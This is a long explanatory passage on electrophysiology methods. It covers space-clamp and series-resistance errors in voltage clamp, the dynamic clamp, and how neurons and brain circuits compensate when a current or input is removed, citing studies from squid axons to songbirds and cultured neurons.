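Spruston and colleagues then modelled a real hippocampal neuron as 149 compartments and adjusted the model to match recordings from two groups of synapses. For a group about 100 micrometres from the cell body, they needed a conductance of 11 nanosiemens in the model to reproduce a measured 10. For another group, 250 to 350 micrometres away, they needed 60 to reproduce a measured 12. Judged by the measurements alone, the two groups would seem about equally strong. The figure of 60 isn't certain, since other combinations of synaptic speed and location could also fit the recordings, but under any given set of assumptions, the measurements underestimated the distant group's conductance far more.

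They also calculated best and worst cases for synapses at the far ends of the dendrites. The clamp would detect between 4 and 41% of a fast conductance, and between 31 and 90% of a slower one. An experimenter can't rely on the reversal potential, the voltage at which the synaptic current changes direction, to reveal the problem. At the end of one branch in the detailed model, the measured reversal potential could be within 10 millivolts of the true one even though the clamp missed 86% of the conductance.

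These calculations treat the dendrites as passive, with a membrane resistance that is constant at every voltage. Bar-Yehuda and Korngreen argued in 2008 that passive cable theory therefore can't justify clamping branched neurons. Dendrites contain voltage-gated channels, and a clamp step meant to study these channels opens them. If this lowers the membrane resistance in the simple cylinder to a tenth, the length constant falls to about 0.3 millimetres and only 8% of a steady voltage change reaches the far end. The open channels also pull the local voltage towards their reversal potential, so the space clamp is worst when the channels under study are open. In simulations with potassium and calcium channels, Bar-Yehuda and Korngreen found serious distortion even in neurons with short dendrites.

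### An effect on the wrong side of the synapse

The fraction of signal lost to imperfect clamping isn't always constant, which can distort comparisons between conditions. *Imperfect Space Clamp Permits Electrotonic Interactions between Inhibitory and Excitatory Synaptic Conductances* (Poleg-Polsky and Diamond, 2011) simulates a common experiment with this problem, in which a neuron receives both excitatory and inhibitory signals and the experimenter wants to measure only the excitation. Inhibitory current reverses at −60 millivolts in the model, so holding the cell at that voltage should eliminate that current.

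One simulation scattered 300 excitatory and 300 inhibitory synapses over a model neuron and clamped the cell body at −60 millivolts. The clamp recorded an average inward current of 0.13 nanoamperes with both kinds active and 0.18 with the inhibition removed, although the excitatory synapses behaved identically in both runs. Excitation had raised the voltage in the dendrites above −60, and the open inhibitory channels then carried some of the current out through the membrane before it could reach the electrode. An experimenter who trusted the clamp would wrongly conclude that inhibition makes the incoming nerve fibres release less transmitter, a mechanism the model did not contain.

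The clamp prevented large voltage deviations only within 20 to 50 micrometres of the cell body. When Poleg-Polsky and Diamond placed one inhibitory input beside one excitatory input, the recorded current fell by 16% when the excitatory receptors were AMPA and by 23% when they were NMDA, whose channels are especially sensitive to voltage. Inhibition at the cell body had no effect, because the clamp held the voltage there. A stem one micrometre thick and only 20 micrometres long between the dendrites and the cell body doubled the error. On thin, distant dendrites, the clamp could miss up to 80% of the signal.

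The error in the measured excitation grew with stronger inhibition but not with stronger excitation. The estimate of one input therefore depends on how active another is. This may have affected studies of retinal cells that respond to movement in one direction. When the stimulus moves the other way, the clamp records more inhibitory current and less excitatory current, which researchers have interpreted as two separate changes in the signals the cell receives. Poleg-Polsky and Diamond point out that one of the changes might be real and the other a product of the clamp, though their simulations show only that this is possible.

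Experiments have confirmed that the errors are large. Williams and Mitchell measured them directly in neurons in 2008. Poleg-Polsky and Diamond describe an experiment on distant synapses in which the standard calculations often gave negative conductances, which are meaningless. Moving the electrode closer to the synapse may not be enough. Many excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs joined to the dendrite by a thin neck, and in 2018 Beaulieu-Laroche and Harnett found that the voltage in the spine could change greatly even when they clamped the dendrite nearby.

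Recording at many voltages instead of one is part of the remedy, because a bend in the plot of current against voltage can reveal channels that a single measurement would miss. But poor voltage control can also straighten the plot. In one of Poleg-Polsky and Diamond's simulations, fitting the curve as a sum of its components gave estimates of 120% of the true AMPA input and only 57% of the true NMDA input.

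### Modelling the amplifier together with the cell

Better hardware can't remove the errors completely, so some physiologists now calculate how the apparatus affected the voltage. In *Resolving Artifacts in Voltage-Clamp Experiments with Computational Modeling*, Lei, Clark and colleagues (2025) modeled the cell and amplifier as one system of equations. The model distinguishes the membrane voltage from the command voltage and includes the amplifier's delays and compensation circuits. It also distinguishes the true series resistance and membrane capacitance from the experimenter's estimates of them.

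Such a model is hard to check in a living cell because the right answer is unknown. Lei and colleagues therefore built an electrical circuit from known components to imitate a cell with a fast current. They clamped the circuit with one amplifier and used a second to measure the voltage the first was meant to control. Up to 80% compensation, the model's predictions were mostly indistinguishable by eye from the measurements. At 95%, where the recordings had complicated overshoots, small differences were visible, but the predictions still had the right shape.

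They then turned to heart muscle cells grown from stem cells, deliberately choosing a method with a high series resistance. In one cell, the resistance was 19.5 megohms and the capacitance 27.4 picofarads. Their product, about half a millisecond, sets how long the membrane takes to approach a new voltage, even before the sodium current interferes. The simulations reproduced how the recorded currents changed as the experimenters increased the compensation. In other cells, with a resistance of only 5.7 megohms in the example shown, the sodium current was largest at a command of −30 millivolts. According to the model, it would have peaked at −10 millivolts with a perfect clamp.

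Some recordings also contained a sodium current that started unusually late. In the model, this happens when the command voltage is just below the level at which sodium channels open in large numbers. A small inward current slightly raises the membrane voltage through the series resistance, which opens more channels and increases the current further, until it surges. A similar problem occurred in Tasaki's axons.

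Averaging over many cells does not remove these errors. Lei and colleagues simulated experiments on 5, 25 and 75 cells with typical resistances and 80% compensation. In each case the average curve understated the peak current by 10 to 30% and placed the peak 10 to 25 millivolts too low. Using more cells made the average more precise but not more accurate, because inward current always pushes the membrane voltage in the same direction. The true values lay outside the error bars. The average curves looked smooth and plausible, even though the individual curves had the steep slopes that indicate a loss of voltage control.

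Researchers report shifts of about this size for mutations that cause disease. Lei and colleagues simulated 15 cells without a mutation and 15 with a hypothetical one that reduces the sodium current but leaves the channels' response to voltage unchanged. They included only recordings with a series resistance below 4 megohms, a strict standard, yet the mutation still appeared to shift the curve by 10 millivolts. The smaller current caused a smaller voltage error, and the difference in error between the two groups looked like a change in how the channels respond to voltage.

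A control group therefore doesn't solve the problem. A normal cell and a mutant, or a cell before and after a drug, receive the same voltage commands, but if the mutation or drug changes the current, the membrane voltages will differ. Overwriting an activation in a transformer has no equivalent of series resistance, though the new value may be one the model would never have produced itself.

Lei and colleagues can work out the true voltage only with a model of the current, which is often what the experiment was meant to discover. They could roughly reproduce the late currents with one published model of the sodium channel but not with another. Their equations also assume the whole cell has a single membrane voltage, so they can't correct for poor voltage control in distant dendrites. For that, Spruston and colleagues recommend building a model of the particular type of neuron and trying a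 range of values for whatever is unknown. Both approaches depend on details that papers often leave out. Lei and colleagues ask experimenters to publish the raw recordings together with each cell's series resistance, capacitance and compensation settings, since nobody can later reconstruct the true membrane voltage without them.

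## The dynamic clamp: adding a conductance and leaving the voltage free

Hodgkin and Huxley had to calculate what their currents do when the membrane voltage is free to change. Two voltage-gated currents and a leak were enough for the squid axon, but many neurons have more. Around 1990, Eve Marder's group used voltage-clamp measurements to build a model of a cell in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that moves the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Marder recalls in an autobiographical essay that the currents they couldn't measure accurately turned out to be critical, and that when they changed one conductance they had to adjust others to compensate.

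Robinson and Kawai (1993) wanted to know what a given conductance does in a cell that is free to fire. Neither voltage clamp nor current clamp shows this directly. As they explain in *Injection of digitally synthesized synaptic conductance transients to measure the integrative properties*, measuring the conductance with a voltage clamp cancels the voltage response, while current clamp shows the voltage but not the conductance. They and Marder's group independently decided to have a computer imitate the extra channels in a cell while leaving its voltage free. Marder's group named this method the dynamic clamp (Sharp, O'Neil and colleagues, 1993). Because the rest of the cell can respond, the experiment measures the total effect of the added conductance.

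### One turn of the loop

An open channel doesn't carry a fixed current. The current it lets into the cell is

I = g(E − V)

where g is the conductance, V the membrane voltage and E the reversal potential. (The outward current in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations is the same quantity with the opposite sign, g(V − E).) As V approaches E the current shrinks to nothing, and beyond E it reverses. A current fixed in advance would keep pushing in the same direction.

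The dynamic clamp reads V, calculates I, injects it through an electrode and starts again. Robinson and Kawai's computer did this every 58.8 microseconds, or about 17,000 times a second. One of their neurons rested at −65 millivolts and had a capacitance of 2.2 picofarads. Suppose the experimenter adds a conductance of 1 nanosiemens with a reversal potential of 0. The computer reads −65 millivolts and injects 1 × (0 + 65) = 65 picoamperes. At rest the cell's own currents cancel out, so over the next 58.8 microseconds the injected current raises the voltage by

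65 pA × 58.8 µs / 2.2 pF ≈ 1.7 mV

The computer now reads −63.3 millivolts and injects 63.3 picoamperes. If the cell later fires and its voltage reaches +20 millivolts, the computer withdraws 20 picoamperes, as real channels of this kind would.

In Robinson and Kawai's experiments, g followed a time course stored in advance, which suits a synapse. For a voltage-gated channel, the computer must also update g on every cycle by solving equations like those for m, h and n. Sharp and colleagues built a system that could do this.

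The experimenter can also add a negative conductance, which no passive channel could provide. Suppose the cell has a natural conductance of 1 nanosiemens with a reversal potential E of 0 millivolts, and the experimenter adds −1 nanosiemens with the same reversal potential. At −65 millivolts, the channels let in 65 picoamperes and the computer takes out 65. The two currents cancel at every other voltage too, because both are proportional to E − V. Ions still flow through the channels, but their current no longer affects the voltage. Subtracting more conductance than the cell has is dangerous, because the net conductance is then negative and drives the voltage away from E, with more force the further it goes.

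### The first experiments

Robinson and Kawai recorded natural synaptic currents under voltage clamp in small, rounded neurons from the rat hippocampus, fitted a curve to the currents' time course, and blocked the natural synapses with drugs. Then they added the same conductance to neurons whose voltage was free to change. The resulting current had a very different time course from the conductance. It peaked about half a millisecond earlier, fell as the voltage rose towards the reversal potential, and then rose again to a small second peak.

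Researchers added two identical excitatory conductance pulses to one neuron and varied the interval between them. At 10 milliseconds or more, the cell didn't fire. The response was largest at 5 milliseconds and declined sharply at shorter intervals, even though the pulses overlapped more and their peak conductance was higher. This would have been hard to predict from a recording at a fixed voltage. However, the result comes from a single cell, and its responses varied most at the 5-millisecond interval.

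Sharp and colleagues first compared the effect of an artificial conductance with the response to GABA in neurons from the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs. GABA, a transmitter that inhibits many neurons, opens channels in these cells that lower the voltage. Prinz, Abbott and Marder write in *The dynamic clamp comes of age* that an artificial conductance with a reversal potential of −75 millivolts lowered the voltage much as GABA did. The artificial conductance also reduced the cell's response to small test pulses of current, which shows that the computer had added a conductance and not just a current.

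Sharp and colleagues next studied proctolin, a peptide that makes some of these neurons fire long, rapid bursts. According to *Proctolin activates an inward current whose voltage dependence is modified by extracellular Ca2+*, voltage-clamp experiments had shown that proctolin turns on an inward current, and this current affects the voltage most near the threshold for firing. They added an artificial version of the current to a neuron in an intact ganglion. They could change its maximum conductance or shift the range of voltages over which it turned on, and the two changes affected the cell differently. An experimenter who only applies the peptide can't vary these properties separately.

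They also connected two neurons that have no natural connection. The computer read the voltage of each cell and used it to set an inhibitory conductance in the other. Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues describe this method in more detail in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*. The experimenter chooses the voltage at which the sending cell begins to release transmitter, how the release grows with voltage, how long the conductance lasts and the voltage at which its current reverses. Renaud-LeMasson's group used the method to wire a simulated neuron into a living lobster ganglion. When they increased one conductance in the simulated cell, it fired more spikes per burst, which delayed the next burst of the real neuron it inhibited and slowed the whole rhythm.

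Heart physiologists had already done something similar. *Dynamic clamp* (Prinz and Cudmore, 2011) traces the idea to a circuit that Tan and Joyner used in 1990 to couple two isolated heart cells through an adjustable resistance, and possibly to a 1979 doctoral thesis. The two fields used different names for the method, and neither 1993 group seems to have known of the other's work.

### Putting a current back

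Researchers usually find out what a channel does by blocking it with a drug, but drugs often have other effects. With the dynamic clamp, an experimenter can check whether those effects matter by blocking the channels and then restoring only their electrical effect. Prinz and colleagues describe an experiment on a neuron of the sea slug *Aplysia* whose spikes grow broader when it fires repeatedly. Two drugs that block potassium channels abolished the broadening, because even the first spikes were now broad. Adding two potassium conductances by computer restored it. Subtracting the same two conductances from an untreated cell reproduced part of the drugs' effect. The restoration is more convincing than the subtraction, because any side effects of the drugs were still present when the broadening returned.

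Subtracting a conductance can also compensate for damage caused by the measurement itself. A sharp electrode punctures the membrane and leaves a leak around it. Certain neurons that pace the leech's heart seemed not to burst when isolated from their partner neurons. When experimenters cancelled the leak with a conductance of −6 nanosiemens, the cell in the published recording began to burst, so the electrode had at least partly prevented the bursting.

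Other experimenters have used the dynamic clamp to imitate the input a neuron would receive in a living brain, because a neuron in a slice of brain tissue gets far less. Prinz and colleagues report that when experimenters added a simulated barrage of excitation and inhibition to a neuron from rat cortex, its firing rate rose less steeply as they injected more current. This effect depended on the barrage changing the cell's conductance, so injecting ordinary current could not have shown it.

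### The resurgent sodium current

Purkinje neurons are large cells of the cerebellum that can fire at high rates without any input. Some of their inactivated sodium channels briefly reopen as the voltage comes back down. Experimenters see this under voltage clamp when they step the voltage to 0 for a few milliseconds and then lower it to about −45 millivolts. A second inward current, called the resurgent current, appears and decays over roughly 12 milliseconds. Because it arrives at the end of one spike, researchers widely assumed that it helps start the next and so sustains rapid firing.

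Genetic evidence seemed to support this. Purkinje neurons from mice without one sodium channel subunit had about half the usual resurgent current and fired more slowly. Adding a modelled resurgent conductance with the dynamic clamp restored the normal rate. But Brown, Lawson and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinterpretation of the Relationship Between Persistent and Resurgent Sodium Currents*, point out that the added conductance also contained some persistent current, the small part of the sodium current that doesn't inactivate. Nobody had checked whether the mutation reduced that as well.

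Brown and colleagues built several versions of the sodium conductance and added them to Purkinje neurons in slices of mouse cerebellum. Doubling the peak resurgent current, from 0.68 to 1.38 nanoamperes, did not significantly change the firing rate. Halving it slowed the cells, but that version also had much less persistent current, so the researchers used an optimization program to look for versions in which the two currents varied separately. With less resurgent current but a similar persistent current, the cells fired as fast as with the original version. With less persistent current, they fired more slowly. Adding a persistent conductance of 3.4 nanosiemens by itself raised the firing rate, nearly threefold in some cells, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

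The likely explanation is that a free cell soon leaves the voltage at which the clamp measured the resurgent current. At −45 millivolts, where the voltage clamp holds the cell, that current is large and fairly long-lasting. Between spikes the voltage is lower, and the resurgent current is small and decays within 2 or 3 milliseconds, whereas the persistent current continues until the next spike. Across seven versions of the conductance, the average current injected 3 milliseconds before the threshold correlated closely with the increase in firing rate (r² = 0.93), while the current at the peak of the spike did not correlate with it. The voltage clamp measured the resurgent current accurately, but the current's size at −45 millivolts was a poor guide to its role in a free cell.

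This is good evidence that extra resurgent current doesn't speed up steady firing. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a cell loses that current, because the neurons kept their own resurgent current throughout. Brown and colleagues subtracted only the persistent current. They also leave open whether the resurgent current contributes to bursts and to the complex spikes that Purkinje neurons fire in response to one of their inputs.

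### Delay, electrodes and missing ions

A real channel responds to the voltage continuously, but the computer holds its current constant until the next reading. If the computer updates the current immediately after each reading and nothing else acts on the voltage, every cycle of length Δt multiplies the distance between V and E by

1 − gΔt/C

In Robinson and Kawai's cell, a conductance of 1 nanosiemens makes gΔt/C about 0.03, and the voltage approaches E smoothly. When gΔt/C is above 1, the voltage overshoots E, and when it is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. Growing overshoots would take about 75 nanosiemens in that cell, or half as much if the current lags a full cycle behind the reading. Results can be distorted even when the loop is stable. *Real-time Control*, a laboratory's summary of its own tests, reports that small timing errors substantially distort the shape of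 spikes but have much less effect on the average firing rate. *A dynamic clamp protocol to artificially modify cell capacitance* recommends lowering the sampling rate from its maximum and checking whether the spikes change.

Faster hardware has largely solved this problem. O'Neil had to write the first program in machine language because computers were so slow, and Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues' simulated neuron advanced in steps of 0.7 milliseconds. Desai, Gray and Johnston (2017), in *A Dynamic Clamp on Every Rig*, reached about 100,000 cycles a second with a microcontroller and other parts costing less than $100, whereas some earlier systems cost up to $6,000. Desai and colleagues say the method did not become standard in its first 25 years because of its cost, the disruption to existing equipment and the technical skill it required.

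The electrode causes an error that speed can't remove. If the same electrode injects current and reads the voltage, its resistance R adds IR to the reading, as Samu, Marra and colleagues (2012), in *Single electrode dynamic clamp with StdpC*, explain. The computer then uses the wrong voltage to calculate the next current, and the loop settles at

I = g(E − V) / (1 + gR)

With a conductance of 10 nanosiemens and 10 megohms of uncorrected electrode resistance, the injected current is 9% too small. With −10 nanosiemens, it is 11% too large, so the experimenter subtracts more conductance than intended. The electrode's capacitance adds another error when the current changes quickly. Using a second electrode, or switching one electrode rapidly between reading voltage and injecting current, avoids most of these errors, but many experimenters use software to estimate the electrode's contribution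 to the measured voltage and remove it.

The dynamic clamp also injects all its current at one point, so the space-clamp problem returns, and the computer can only roughly imitate channels on distant dendrites. Brown and colleagues injected their current at the cell body, although the sodium channels that start spikes in Purkinje neurons lie along the first part of the axon. An experimenter can instead put the electrode on a dendrite or add a model of the dendrite to the calculation, but in the second case the result also depends on that model.

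The injected current also consists of the wrong ions. In *Dynamic clamping human and rabbit atrial calcium current*, a study of heart cells, the current that replaces the calcium current consists mainly of potassium, chloride or aspartate from the pipette. Because no calcium enters, the effects that depend on its entry don't occur, such as the opening of other channels that calcium controls. The study's equations for the calcium channel include a factor for the calcium inside the cell, which the experimenters fixed at 0.5. Injecting a current without the calcium can be useful because it separates the channel's electrical effect from its chemical one, but it doesn't fully restore the channel's function.

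The computer adds only what the experimenter's equations describe, and those equations usually come from voltage-clamp data. If series resistance made a sodium current seem to turn on at a voltage 10 millivolts too low, the simulated channels will open at that same wrong voltage. Unlike a complete model, the dynamic clamp needs correct equations for only one current. The living cell supplies everything else, including processes that nobody has discovered yet. The recording is too short, however, to include slow responses such as the cell replacing its channels.

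## Neurons that compensate for what was removed

A cell can start to make up for a lost current long before it replaces any channels. A drug that blocks some channels changes the membrane voltage, which alters the current through the other channels within milliseconds. Slower responses take minutes or days, and a whole brain area can recover after losing one of its inputs. An experimenter who removes something therefore sees the effects of the loss and the response together, and how much each contributes depends on how long the experimenter waits.

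### Within a single burst

A Purkinje neuron isolated from a mouse's cerebellum typically fires a burst of two or three spikes after a one-millisecond pulse of current. Between the first two spikes, the inward sodium and calcium currents slightly exceed the outward potassium currents, and the difference raises the voltage to the next spike. Because this difference is much smaller than the currents themselves, one might expect a modest loss of sodium current to stop the burst.

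Experimenters tested this with tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. With about a quarter of the sodium current blocked, all seven cells still fired bursts. With half blocked, seven out of ten did. Bursting stopped in every cell only when three quarters of the current was blocked.

To find out what kept the bursts going, the experimenters recorded a normal burst and a half-blocked burst from the same cell, then used each recording as the command for an action potential clamp. The calcium current was 19% smaller in the half-blocked burst, but the potassium currents shrank more, by 45% through channels that calcium opens and by 56% through purely voltage-gated channels. With less outward current to oppose it, the reduced inward current could still trigger another spike.

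The potassium currents fell because the voltage had changed. With less sodium current, the first spike peaked at 38 millivolts instead of 44, so fewer potassium channels opened. After the spike, the voltage was −72 millivolts instead of −67, which made the channels close faster and weakened the force driving potassium out. The experimenters used artificial waveforms to measure the two effects separately. The lower peak reduced the voltage-gated potassium current to about 85% of its normal value, and the lower voltage afterwards halved what remained. Together these effects predict a 58% fall, close to the 56% fall in the half-blocked bursts, although the experimenters thought such close agreement was partly a coincidence.

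Holding the cell's voltage to its original burst would have hidden this compensation, because the voltage-gated potassium channels would have carried the same current with and without the poison. The experimenter might then have wrongly predicted that the burst would fail.

Neurons responded differently to a permanent loss. In mice without one of the sodium channel genes, the sodium current of Purkinje neurons was about half its normal size, yet 13 out of 16 cells still fired bursts, compared with 18 out of 19 from normal littermates. The calcium current between spikes was 122% larger in the cells without the gene, or about 2.2 times normal. These cells had about 1.7 times the normal calcium current in a standard voltage-clamp test, and the altered shape of their bursts activated it about 1.3 times as effectively. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the increase.

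The calcium current had a different role in the mutants. In normal cells it tends to end bursts, because it triggers a potassium current that outweighs it, and blocking the calcium current strengthens bursting. In the mutants its net effect was to promote bursts. An experimenter who studied only the mutants would therefore wrongly conclude that the calcium current promotes bursts in normal cells.

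### From minutes to days

In the stomatogastric ganglion of lobsters, each neuron in the network that moves the rear of the stomach fires at its own point in a repeating cycle. Two opposing currents help set this timing. After a neuron is inhibited, the A-type potassium current (I_A) delays its return to firing, and an inward current (I_h) speeds it up.

Dopamine upsets the balance between I_A and I_h. *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop* (Krenz, Hooper and colleagues, 2013) describes how one of these neurons fires about 20% earlier in the cycle after 10 minutes of dopamine, largely because I_A has fallen. After an hour, the timing is back to normal even though the dopamine is still there. The neuron has also reduced I_h, which restores the ratio between the two currents.

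To find out what triggers the fall in I_h, Krenz's group silenced the ganglion with tetrodotoxin, then used a voltage clamp either to hold the neuron at rest or to drive it repeatedly through the slow oscillation it had shown before. In dopamine, I_h fell in the neurons driven through the oscillation and rose in those held at rest. Without dopamine, the oscillation made no significant difference. Dopamine therefore both disturbs the timing and makes I_h sensitive to the neuron's activity, which lets the neuron correct the disturbance.

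Neurons can make such corrections without producing new channels. *Rapid homeostatic plasticity of intrinsic excitability* describes two currents in another network, where reducing either one quickly increases the other. The proposed mechanism is a change to channel proteins that the cell has already made.

Over days, neurons can also change how many channels of a given type they have. In *Activity-Independent Homeostasis in Rhythmically Active Neurons* (2003), MacLean, Zhang and colleagues injected lobster neurons with RNA for Shal, the protein that forms the A-type channels. I_A increased greatly, but the firing hardly changed, because I_h had increased in proportion. Blocking I_h with a drug revealed the effect of the extra I_A.

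*Distribution of Ih Channels and their Function in the Stomatogastric Ganglion* (Göritz, 2008) extended the experiment to more types of neuron. Three days after the injection, I_A was 72 to 400% larger, and in one type I_h had nearly doubled. Changes of only 10 to 25% in I_A normally alter these neurons' firing strongly, but here the only significant changes were a slower rise in voltage before firing in one type and smaller spikes in another. The coupling worked in only one direction, since adding I_h channels did not increase I_A.

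What the cell detects is less certain. MacLean and colleagues found that a mutant Shal protein that carries no current also increased I_h, which suggests that the cell responds to the protein rather than to a change in its own firing. Göritz repeated the test in four pairs of neurons and found no significant increase. She used only moderate voltage steps because larger ones also produced an unidentified inward current, especially in neurons injected with RNA. That current may have inflated the earlier measurements, though four pairs are too few to rule out a real increase.

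### Two ways to lose the same channel

Fruit flies offer a cleaner test of what the cell detects. In *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis*, Kulik, Jones and colleagues (2019) removed the Shal current from the motor neurons of fly larvae, either by stopping the neurons from making the channel protein or by changing a single amino acid in the channel's pore, so that the neurons still made the protein but it carried no current.

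The neurons fired at a normal rate in both cases. But when the experimenters suddenly blocked the current in normal neurons with a drug, the firing rate rose, and strong stimulation drove some cells to a voltage at which they could no longer fire properly. The drug did not change the firing of neurons with the blocked pore, which is good evidence that it acted on the Shal current. The current therefore restrains firing, and neurons that have permanently lost it compensate.

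The neurons compensated for the lost potassium current differently depending on whether the channel protein was missing or its pore was blocked. Without the protein, the cells increased the activity of several other potassium channel genes. This required Krüppel, a protein that switches genes on and off and is almost absent from the normal larval nervous system. With a blocked pore, the activity of these genes did not change, and the cells instead strengthened a slower potassium current by some other means. Kulik and colleagues conclude that neurons have at least two feedback systems, one that responds to activity and one that responds to a missing protein.

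This supports MacLean's general idea that cells can monitor a channel protein separately from its current, although the specific link between Shal and I_h remains in doubt. It also means that losing the Shal current has no single effect. The two kinds of fly lack the same current and fire at the same rate, but Kulik and colleagues found that they differ in behaviour and in how their synapses adapt.

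Compensation can also be large enough to reverse the expected result. *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* describes how researchers tried to make fly neurons more excitable by adding a bacterial sodium channel. The cells fired less and had fewer of their own sodium channels where spikes begin. Someone who measured only the firing would conclude that a sodium current inhibits these neurons.

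### Silencing a brain area and destroying it

Experimenters can silence a brain area for minutes with a drug or for milliseconds with light, and they often assume that any change in behaviour reveals what the area does. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues tested this assumption on two skills that survive permanent destruction of the silenced area.

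The first was a lever task in which rats had to press twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats that have learned it can still do it after losing their motor cortex. But when the experimenters injected the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, performance dropped sharply, even though the drug reached a much smaller volume of tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of the injected rats, and the rat's movements were unaffected when they tested it 10 days afterwards.

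The second skill was the courtship song of the zebra finch. The brain area Nif excites another area, HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Injections slightly above Nif had no such effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC. Birds whose Nif was destroyed sang normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery.

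A recovery had gone unobserved during those two days. To observe it, the experimenters implanted electrodes that could destroy Nif with a current while recording from HVC in a freely moving bird. They succeeded in destroying Nif on one side in 4 of 11 birds. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The birds began singing again after about an hour. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day both the song and HVC's activity pattern had largely returned to their earlier form. HVC's activity changed more when the current destroyed more of Nif, so the change was probably caused by the loss of Nif rather than by the current itself.

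Otchy and colleagues also simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, and the chain often stopped early. Letting the neurons adjust their thresholds or the strength of their synapses restored the chain. Such adjustments would therefore be enough for recovery, but the simulation does not show that HVC makes them.

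In an intact bird, the song depends on Nif's input, but Nif doesn't store the song. The birds recovered their own individual songs without practising, so the pattern must have survived elsewhere. Nif probably supplies excitation that HVC needs until it adapts. In a later experiment on four birds, reported in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond flashes of light on Nif's nerve endings in HVC caused no significant change in the song. This suggests that HVC can tolerate some disturbance of the input. The two results don't conflict, because a brief disturbance is much milder than removing the input altogether.

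A behaviour can recover without the original mechanism returning. According to *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, songbirds lose their song for 30 to 90 days after experimenters permanently mute many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. They eventually sing much as before, but when they are not singing, single neurons in HVC still fire less than normal and one of the rhythms there remains unusually strong.

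### One hemisphere or both

Brain areas usually come in pairs, and one side can compensate for the other. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Neurons in the premotor cortex stay active through the delay, and their activity predicts the movement. In models, positive feedback can sustain such activity but tends to make it fragile, because the feedback can also amplify a disturbance.

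When Li's group briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the course it would have taken anyway. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this recovery could mean either that each hemisphere can restore its own activity or that the other hemisphere had kept the plan and passed it back. Silencing both sides could distinguish between these explanations. When Li's group did so, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. So each hemisphere can apparently maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets an undisturbed side repair the other.

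This compensation differs from the songbird's, in which HVC had to adjust to a permanent loss. The silenced hemisphere needed no new adjustment because the other hemisphere still had a copy of the plan when the silencing ended.

Silencing one side can therefore make an area seem less important than it is. *A cortico-collicular pathway for motor planning in a memory-dependent perceptual decision task* reports that disturbing a pathway from the cortex to the midbrain on one side biased the animals' choices but did not measurably reduce their sensitivity to the stimulus. Disturbing both sides did reduce it, depending on the demands on memory. In the one-sided experiments, the other hemisphere may have compensated, or the strong bias may have masked a subtler loss of sensitivity.

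The compensating neurons may also be in a different brain area. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, gives the example of rapid eye movements, which either the frontal eye field in the cortex or the superior colliculus in the midbrain can trigger. Permanent damage to one of these areas causes only temporary problems, but damage to both causes lasting ones. An experimenter who destroyed only one of the two areas in each animal, and tested the animals only after they had recovered, might conclude that neither area was needed.

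### Clamping the firing rate

Compensation is hard to study when its possible triggers always change together. If neurons in a culture dish are quiet for a day, their excitatory synapses grow stronger, an effect called synaptic scaling. The trigger could equally be the reduced firing or the reduced signalling at the synapses, because neurons that fire less also release less transmitter. The usual explanation was that each neuron detects its own reduced firing and strengthens its inputs.

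Fong, Newman and colleagues (2015), in *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking*, first compared the drugs tetrodotoxin and CNQX. Tetrodotoxin stopped all spikes for 24 hours. CNQX, which blocks the AMPA receptors that carry most fast excitatory signals, reduced spiking only partly. The experimenters then measured synaptic strength by using a voltage clamp to record the small currents that single packets of transmitter produce. These currents had grown by 47% after tetrodotoxin and by 43% after CNQX. If reduced firing triggered this growth, we would expect tetrodotoxin to have the larger effect, unless the response had already reached its limit.

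To separate the two possible triggers, the experimenters clamped the firing rate of the whole culture. They gave the neurons a light-sensitive channel, measured the culture's firing with an array of electrodes and used its firing rate before the drug as the target. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer compared the number of spikes so far with the number expected at the target rate. If there had been too few, it delivered a 10-millisecond flash of blue light, which usually set off a burst. With this stimulation, cultures treated with CNQX kept firing at their normal rate for the full 24 hours, even though their AMPA receptors were blocked.

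CNQX could have strengthened the synapses directly, by cutting off transmission, or indirectly, by reducing spiking. In some of the treated cultures, light held spiking at its original level, which blocked the indirect route. Their synapses grew just as much as those of treated cultures left in the dark, so the growth did not require reduced spiking. In Pearl's terms, the experiment measured the natural direct effect of the drug.

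The experimenters also tried the reverse, keeping the neurons silent with tetrodotoxin while adding a second drug that enlarged the remaining AMPA currents. The synapses grew less than with tetrodotoxin alone, but they still grew somewhat, probably because the second drug restored only part of the normal transmission.

The firing-rate clamp was looser than a voltage clamp. It held the total firing rate of hundreds of neurons, not the rate of each one, and the light could add spikes but not remove them. Fong and colleagues checked that the bursts had a normal shape and let a normal amount of calcium into the cells, which matters because calcium was thought to signal a cell's firing rate. Their result conflicts with an earlier study that blocked spikes only at the cell body and left transmission intact. In that study, AMPA receptors accumulated at the synapses, as they should if the loss of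 firing were the trigger.

Inhibitory synapses followed the opposite rule. In *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*, Gonzalez-Islas, Sabra and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of experiment on synapses that use the inhibitory transmitter GABA. These synapses weaken when a culture is quiet, which also helps to restore firing. After a day of CNQX, they had fallen to about half their normal strength, but they did not weaken at all when light kept the firing rate at its earlier level.

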